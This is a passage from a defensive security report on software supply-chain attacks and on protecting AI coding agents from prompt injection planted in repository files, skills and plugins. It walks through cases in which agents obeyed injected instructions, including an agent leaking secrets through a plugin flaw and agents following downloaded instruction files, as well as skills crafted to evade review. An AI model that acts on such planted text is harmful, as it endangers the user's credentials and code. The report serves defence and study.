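Level 2 already defeats some common attacks. An impostor who registers a package under a similar name can't produce a record that names the genuine repository. According to SLSA, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means that the user trusts the platform instead of each developer who can influence the build. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that they don't write, so whoever controls that workflow has to be trustworthy.

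No Build Level covers what the source code does. If the source is malicious, a Level 3 service can build it faithfully and issue an accurate record of the build. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which records whether a commit's branch was protected, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. A company can require both kinds of record before it accepts a package.

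### Sigstore and trusted publishing

Signing used to require a private key that the developer had to store safely for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this by issuing a short-lived key tied to an identity the signer already has, such as an email account or a build job on GitHub. It also records the signature in a public log, where the project can look for signatures it didn't make.

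*Trusted publishing* applies a similar idea to uploads. The maintainers tell npm which repository and workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity, and npm accepts a short-lived credential. This leaves no long-lived token to steal. Someone used a token of that kind to publish the altered Cline CLI. Since npm can identify the workflow that sent the package, it can also attach a build record with little extra effort from the maintainers.

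But Nesbitt points out that the workflow's identity is now the publishing credential. Anyone who gets code into that workflow can publish a release.

The word "signed" also covers very different assurances. Debian and Fedora, two Linux distributions, build packages on their own machines from source that vetted packagers upload, then sign the result. npm and similar registries accept uploads from anyone with an account. A registry's signature shows only that the file matches what someone uploaded, so a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

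That narrower assurance is still useful. When an attacker replaced Anthropic's extension in the cache of Cursor's marketplace, the original registry still had a clean copy. A code editor that checked a signature made before the swap would have rejected the replacement, but it would have accepted a malicious version that came from Anthropic's own account.

### The TanStack compromise

The most thorough public test of these records came on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The malicious versions carried the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) notes that npm accepted them through TanStack's legitimate trusted-publishing arrangement and that the attackers had not modified the publishing workflow.

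A day earlier, an outsider had opened a harmless-looking pull request. One of TanStack's workflows ran the outsider's code with the main repository's privileges, which let the code poison a cache that the release job used later. When maintainers merged unrelated changes, the release job restored the altered files from that cache. The attackers' code then took the job's short-lived credential and published directly to npm, bypassing TanStack's release conditions. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* emphasises that nobody stole an npm token.

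All 84 malicious versions had cryptographically valid build records. The records listed the correct repository and workflow and the main branch, just as records for genuine releases did. Checking these details would not have stopped a user from installing the malware.

The packages' attestations had valid signatures but did not meet Build Level 3. Several press reports described them as valid Level 3 attestations, which SLSA said confused the signature with the level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the platform that built the packages didn't meet the Level 3 requirements for isolation. The attack planted false entries in another build's cache, reached the platform's secrets, and influenced a later build's environment, all of which a Level 3 platform must prevent a build from doing.

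SLSA is defending its own framework here, but the argument is sound and easy to check. The specification forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, and a platform that enforced this rule would have kept the attackers' files out of the release job. If npm's standard record stops at Level 2, though, a project can follow npm's recommended practice and remain open to the same attack, and its users will still see a valid record.

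Part of the failure was outside SLSA's scope, because the attack began with an unsafe workflow trigger and SLSA doesn't assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe or its permissions are wider than necessary. Attackers also use that kind of mistake to steal publishing credentials without touching a build. SLSA's Source Track probably wouldn't have helped either. The malicious code never entered TanStack's main branch, so an accurate record of that branch's commits and reviews would have shown nothing wrong.

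A fault in the malware gave the attack away. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs ended in failure even though they had already published packages. Standard tools for checking SLSA records don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which would have caught this attack within minutes. Outside researchers noticed the packages after about 20 minutes, and TanStack learned of the attack from them. TanStack has acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the tests had passed.

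A more dependable check is to have a *rebuilder*, an independent party, build the package from the same source on its own machines. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected such a build, and if the build always produces identical files, comparing the rebuilt package with the published one would have revealed the difference. This requires more than signing does, because a third party has to pay for the machines and users have to trust that party instead.

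### Valid records on later malicious releases

TanStack has since removed the unsafe workflow pattern, cleared its caches and pinned the GitHub actions it uses to exact hashes. Other projects had similar incidents afterwards. On 28 August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reported ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance.

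Attackers compromised the npm package of Tensorlake, which provides sandboxes and cloud services. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone pushed malicious files to the repository's main branch under a maintainer's name on 7 October, and the project's own release workflow published them as version 0.5.144 a day later.

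Better isolation would not have stopped this release, because the malicious code was in the source and a Level 3 platform would have built it correctly. The Source Track could help, because a strict user could demand evidence of review, which a push that bypassed review would lack. This works only if the project normally requires review, which many small projects can't do.

| Release | How the malicious code got in | Build record | What a record of commits and reviews could have shown |
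|---|---|---|---|
| Cline CLI 2.3.0 | Published from a user account with a stolen token | Missing | Nothing unusual, as the change was never in the repository |
| TanStack, 84 versions | Through the release job's cache | Valid, with the right repository and workflow | Nothing unusual, for the same reason |
| Tensorlake 0.5.144 | Pushed to the main branch under a maintainer's name | Not reported | A change without review, if the project required review |

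The Cline case is the clearest argument for build records, since the lack of one helped StepSecurity spot the altered release. When a project always supplies a record, a missing one is strong evidence of trouble. But attackers can produce records too. The worm in the Tensorlake package creates Sigstore provenance when it republishes a victim's other packages. As more worms do this, the presence of a record becomes weaker evidence, so users have to check which repository and workflow it names.

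### Skills and instruction files, which nobody compiles

Tidetable's `AGENTS.md` has no build step. The file in the repository is the file the model reads, so a build record could show only that some job had copied it. A user can get the same assurance by comparing two hashes. If a skill's author distributes it inside an npm package or a plugin bundle, a build record is useful because it connects the bundle to a commit.

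For text, most of the useful evidence is about its source. A Source Track record for `AGENTS.md` could show which account proposed a line, which account approved it, and whether the branch's rules were in force at the time. This is better evidence than Git's own history, which the Miasma worm filled with false names and dates. A record from the hosting service would at least identify the account whose credentials were used for the push, although someone who stole a maintainer's token would still appear as the maintainer.

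Such a record also starts only when the text enters the repository. For the release-notes skill, it would show a maintainer's properly reviewed commit, but not the stranger who wrote the skill. If an agent drafted `AGENTS.md`, the record would name the person who committed it, not the agent. *Agentic process evidence* finds the same gap in *bills of materials*, which list a product's components but don't record how each change came about, for example which model wrote it or whether anyone checked it.

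Even a complete history would not prove that the instructions are benign. Review means that somebody approved the text, but that person may not have seen or understood all of it. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes skills written to get past review. People can also miss malicious instructions in plain view. None of the 15 people in Kao and colleagues' study identified the malicious instruction in the READMEs they were given to improve.

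Review of ordinary code has the same weakness, but it is probably worse for instructions. A project can test its code, but few projects have any test for what a sentence in a skill will make an agent do. Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on who follows it, so a reviewer can't settle the question once for all users. Schmotz and colleagues tested one such instruction, an order to copy documents to a central server.

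### Signing skills and plugins

NVIDIA already signs skills, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file that sits in the skill's folder and by default covers every other file there, including scripts and reference documents. This matters because an attacker can leave `SKILL.md` alone and change a script it calls. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind SLSA, first designed the signature format for signing AI models.

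The author signs the folder only after scanning the skill, fixing serious findings or explaining why they are acceptable, and filling in a card that names the owner, the intended use and the risks. NVIDIA correctly states that scanning and signing solve different problems. The signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, and the scan is the only step that checks for malice. AIR's test skill passed an NVIDIA scanner, and a signature on its files would have stayed valid after AIR changed the page it linked to.

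Users also have to verify the signature before they install the skill, using a separate tool and NVIDIA's certificate. The signature doesn't protect anyone who skips this step. An agent program that refused unsigned or altered skills by default would protect far more people, but would also block most of the skills strangers publish today.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* presents a system that checks Sigstore signatures on *agent cards*, files that describe an agent to other software. Its audit mode logs failures without blocking cards, because not every team will have signed its cards at the start. Once a team turns audit mode off, a card whose signature fails the check can't become active. An attacker could avoid the check by removing the signature, so the team would also need to refuse unsigned cards.

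Research proposals go further than these products, mostly on paper.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would record or check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | A trust score based partly on provenance and signing | Signing itself, which it defers to a later version |
| *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* | A verification level that decides when a person must approve an action | Harm within the abilities a verified skill declares |
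| *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* | A signed statement, with proofs, that a skill stays within its declared abilities | Whether those abilities serve the user |
| *Harnessing Agent Skills* | Which skills, in which versions, took part in a particular run | Prevention, since it records what happened |

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) adapts SLSA to skills, but its four levels don't correspond to SLSA's three Build Levels, and its highest requires formal verification. A skill's level in that scheme therefore can't be compared with a package's Build Level.

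*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) criticises agent programs for treating a signature plus a clearance as trust. In its scheme, a person must approve every irreversible action that an unverified skill attempts. A verified skill needs approval only for actions beyond those it declared. This makes better use of a signature than a yes-or-no check at installation, because the signature affects what the skill may do.

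*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that skills carry evidence the agent program can recheck, so users wouldn't have to trust the signer. A proof that a skill can't contact the network would be worth more than any history of its authors. Such a proof would still not detect the financial adviser skill on ClawHub that always recommended its publisher's referral links, because giving advice was within its declared purpose.

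The record described in *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) would be most useful after an incident. If a skill turned out to be malicious, a company could find which runs had used it and replace the credentials those runs could reach. The paper acknowledges that the effort of collecting and matching the records is a drawback.

Adoption of pinning and signing appears to be low, though the evidence is patchy. NVIDIA observes that many registries can identify who uploaded an item, but far fewer let developers verify the item itself. ClawHub required no signatures in February, and Workloft had not fully pinned anything before December. A common format may help signing spread, because tools that sign or verify plugins could support one format instead of several. In August, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published a shared plugin standard, which GitHub's *Agent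 Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes as a way to build a plugin once for all compatible agents. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

Tidetable's maintainers can do a lot without waiting for any of this. Their copy of the release-notes skill is already pinned, because it changes only when someone commits a change. They should record the marketplace address and the exact version they copied, so they can check later whether the author's account had been hijacked. In `triage.yml`, they can pin each outside action to a commit hash and review updates on a schedule. They can't pin the issue-tracker server this way, because the company that runs it can change its tool descriptions without sending them a new file.

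## Defences that limit what untrusted text can cause

No hash or signature covers what Tidetable's issue-tracker server will return next week, but an agent that fixes bugs may have to read it. Several defences therefore let untrusted text reach the model and limit what that text can cause. Filtering out malicious text beforehand is less dependable, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive testing defeated many published filters.

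### Ranking instructions by source

AI companies train their models to obey some sources over others, so that an instruction on a web page has less authority than the same instruction from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, defines six levels of authority.

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody else can override |
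| System | OpenAI's system messages and related rules |
| Developer | Instructions from the developer who builds on the model |
| User | The user's messages |
| Guideline | Defaults that a user or developer can change, even implicitly |
| No authority | Tool results, attachments, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

When instructions conflict, the higher level wins, and within a level the later instruction wins.

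A repository's instruction file has the lowest level of authority by default if the agent reads it through a tool. But a user can give it more authority without mentioning it. When someone asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow AGENTS.md, the README and relevant code comments. The model has to judge how far this authority extends. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user when an instruction could have serious side effects. It should also consider where the text came from. For example, OpenAI says an AGENTS.md file in the current folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in the user's downloads.

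On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, OpenAI moved the duty to limit side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. It also added rules on context, which includes files and tool results. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

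Anthropic uses fewer fixed levels and relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, and is not bound to follow them. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and then do what the user wants.

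Both companies therefore treat a stranger's file as having only the authority that the user's request gives it. In practice, the agent program can present a file's text as if it came from the user, as Claude Code does when it sends CLAUDE.md as a user message.

Plugins can pass untrusted text to the model as if it were trusted. Red Hat describes a flaw of this kind that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel reserved for trusted messages. The researchers disguised five malicious instructions as ordinary project conventions, and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked environment variables and local secrets in all five cases. Anthropic closed the report because the user had trusted the folder. The model may have ranked its sources as Anthropic intended, since the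 plugin had given a stranger's text a higher rank than it deserved.

A file's location is also a poor guide to its author. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, by rulestack, summarises tests by Forever Security in which a web page saved a file to the downloads folder without a click. When the file had the name of an instruction file, Codex obeyed it in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half. OpenAI's example contrasts an AGENTS.md file in the working folder with a text file in the downloads folder, but the two folders are the same when a user starts an agent in the downloads folder.

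*Where the check lives* (2026) raises a more basic objection. In a beta feature of Claude Code, messages between sessions have labels that state how far to trust them. No program enforces these labels, so they work only if the model follows them, even though the attacker is trying to persuade that same model.

The best reply is that a learned ranking can still stop most attacks. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 *system card* for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the new model's tests. It gives results from Shade, a tool by the security company Gray Swan that adapts its attacks to the model. In coding tasks no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no safeguards besides the model itself. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning turned on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6%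 of the scenarios. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%.

Newer models seem to have improved on this. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Claude Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show better resistance to direct prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. This matters less for repositories, whose text reaches the model indirectly.

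A score of zero in a coding test is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that one tool found. The tuned repositories in *Trojan Horse* defeated Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in Anthropic's test. An attacker who can publish many packages or open many issues also gets many attempts. Ranking is worth having because it lowers the success rate of each attempt, but it will sometimes fail, and the remaining defences should be designed to work when it does.

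### Separating control from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that uses ordinary software to limit what untrusted text can cause. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to send a test report to the maintainers' email address, which is in Tidetable's README. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps.

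1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but not the README. It writes a short program that reads the README, extracts an email address and sends the report there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program and fetches the README.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the README and returns one value, which must be an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from.
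5. Before sending the report, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy. The policy might require the user's approval for any recipient that came from a file other people can edit.

If a stranger has added a sentence to the README that tells agents to delete the project, the second model may try to follow it. But that model can only return an email address, and the program has no line that deletes anything. The stranger can still replace the maintainers' address with another one, because that value comes from the file. The policy in step 5 is there to catch a bad value.

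Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, with 629 injection tests. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost.

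These guarantees cover what the agent does with data but don't ensure that the data is true. If the developer asks for a summary of the README, a stranger's text can still make the summary misleading.

The loss would probably be larger for coding. An agent that repairs software usually can't write its whole plan before it reads the files, because an error message determines which file to open next. If the user asks it to follow the setup notes, the actions it must take are in the notes. AgentDojo's tasks mostly don't have this structure, so the small loss there is weak evidence about debugging.

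In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to less predictable work. Before the agent looks at the screen, their planner writes a complete plan with branches for what might appear there. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add an action to the plan but could still influence which branch the agent took.

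CapScope, from Peking University, controls the agent's permissions instead of requiring a complete plan. It issues permissions outside the text the model reads, so that text cannot create new ones. According to *Where the check lives*, a conventional list of forbidden commands let through 46 of 75 injected attacks, while CapScope let through three. The average time rose from 145 to 316 seconds. A developer might accept that delay more readily for an unattended job than for an interactive session.

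For a narrow task, the application can set the limits without a planning model. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* (alokrm, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises support tickets. Before the model reads anything, the application records who is asking, which ticket the agent may read and where the summary may go. If the ticket contains an instruction to send an email, the request fails even if the model tries to carry it out, because sending email is not part of the task. Tidetable's issue-labelling job can work the same way because the maintainers know the permitted actions in advance, whereas a developer chasing an unfamiliar bug does not.

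### Limiting combinations of power

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply to open-ended work. It names three properties of an agent and allows at most two of them in one session:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. The rule is designed on the assumption that injections will succeed. It is meant to prevent the usual theft, in which an attacker needs a way to get instructions to the agent, something to steal and a way to send it out.

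When a developer clones Tidetable to fix a bug and starts an agent under their own account, the agent usually has all three properties. It reads strangers' text, can reach the developer's keys and other projects, and can run commands with a network connection. The developer can remove any one of these.

| Property removed | How the work changes | What a stranger's text could still cause |
|---|---|---|
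| Untrusted input | The agent reads only what the developer wrote or has reviewed | Very little, but the agent can hardly work on Tidetable |
| Private data | The agent works in a container that holds only the public code and no keys | A harmful patch, or misuse of the container and its connection |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent reads files and proposes a patch, which the developer applies | Misleading advice or harmful code in the proposal |

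The second option suits this task best. Tidetable's code is already public, so a thief who copies it gains nothing, and the agent can still run the tests. This option wouldn't suit a company whose source code is secret, because that code is private data. That company would have to cut the network connection or have someone approve each outside contact.

Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even if it has no access to private data. Meta's diagram had labelled that combination safe, and Meta later changed the label to "lower risk". The Rules File Backdoor shows why Willison was right, because the agent needed no private data to add an attacker's script to a web page. Meta's original article had already said that meeting the rule is not enough to protect an agent from other threats. The rule is therefore best treated as a minimum for any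 agent that works without human supervision.

The properties can also be hard to count correctly. The workflow file for Cline's triage job didn't show the route through the cache to the publishing tokens, so a reviewer who dismissed the job's one API key as minor would have counted two properties and approved the design.

Sessions are not fully separate either, because an agent with keys can run a build script that an agent without keys changed in an earlier session. The developer therefore has to review the first session's changes before the second begins, or treat the changed files as untrusted input.

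### Sandboxes and withheld credentials

A sandbox can remove the second or third property whatever the model does. In October 2025 Anthropic described a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts both files and network connections. Anthropic said both restrictions are needed because an agent with an open connection can send out anything it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can change something outside the sandbox that gets it a connection. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This also helps security, because people who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them.

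When a task needs a credential, the agent program can keep it outside the sandbox and let a trusted intermediary use it. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy checks Git requests, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. A hijacked agent can still push bad code to that branch, but it can't steal the credential, so the attacker's access ends with the session.

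OpenAI has adopted similar limits for agents that run continuously. Each of its "dots" has its own computer, and a separate check runs before the agent acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). When OpenAI runs persistent agents such as OpenClaw internally, it combines Codex's sandbox with automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for the agent. The separate identity lets a company withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee it works for.

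Even a sandbox that works perfectly leaves some risks. An attacker can still use anything inside it, including the project's source code and any credentials the tests use. The attacker could also send data out through any permitted destination, as happened with GitHub in "Comment and Control". The finished work also leaves the sandbox, so a patch can contain a harmful line, and a changed hook or test script can run later on the developer's own machine.

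A more practical complaint is that strict sandboxes block access developers need. Besides the package registry, some projects' tests need a database or a cloud service, so developers are tempted to turn the sandbox off. Often they can allow a narrower exception instead, for example by giving the tests an account that contains only invented data. This doesn't work for an agent that manages live servers, because its task requires the dangerous access. Such an agent should take instructions only from people its operator has authorised, and a person should approve any step that is hard to undo.

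### What official and industry guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first risk on the list is agent goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection. The fourth is the agentic supply chain, meaning the tools, plugins, prompts and other components that an agent gets from third parties, sometimes while it is running.

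OWASP recommends that organisations admit only approved components, pin them, check their signatures and run them in isolation. It also recommends keeping prompts and configuration under version control, reviewing every change, and having a way to disable a compromised component everywhere at once. These measures are based on a principle it calls "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires.

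A two-person project like Tidetable can't implement all these controls. The incidents suggest that a small project should begin with isolation, because isolation and limited credentials protect users even against components that are malicious from the start, whereas pins and signatures help only if the approved version was sound.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. It recommends using ordinary software to limit the damage a successful injection can do. It also advises against giving a model access to privileged tools while it processes an outsider's text. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, it advises against using a language model for that purpose.

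That last recommendation, applied to whole products, would rule out most coding agents, which routinely read outsiders' text. It is more useful when applied to one power at a time. For example, Tidetable's maintainers can let an agent read every issue but forbid any agent that has read one to publish a release.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) likewise advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deployment, and to require human approval at important points. It recognises that people tend to trust automated systems too much, which is a good reason to save approvals for rare and serious actions. TechRepublic would always require approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. For everything else, it recommends that the application check each tool call against the user's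 permissions.

Red Hat's August 2026 advice covers Claude Code plugins. A plugin runs with all the user's permissions and without a sandbox, so most of its measures aim to keep malicious code out of the plugin. Red Hat advises maintainers to require review for every change, prevent administrators from bypassing the rules, assign named owners to workflow files, and publish only from protected release tags. Maintainers should also document which data the plugin reads and sends, and test the promises they make about it. For example, if a plugin is supposed to make no network calls, an automated test should fail when it makes one.

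Red Hat also offers users an audit that takes about five minutes. They check whether the project reviews its changes, uses tagged releases and has a contact for security reports. Then they read the two parts that Red Hat considers most dangerous, the hook that runs at the start of a session and the skill files. It names four warning signs in a skill:

- It reaches for files that its task doesn't need.
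- It sends data off the machine.
- Its wording claims priority over the user's request.
- Its presentation encourages the reader to skim.

A legitimate skill may show most of these signs, so the user has to check whether the skill's purpose justifies each one. For example, a skill that checks a project's configuration does not need to read cloud credentials.

A determined attacker can prepare a repository that passes this audit. Red Hat concedes this and calls the audit a way of reading signals, not verification. Five minutes of reading is still much better than none, since it would expose a careless attacker and show how many accounts someone would have to compromise. But the audit doesn't include running the plugin in a container without credentials, which would help most when the reader misses something.
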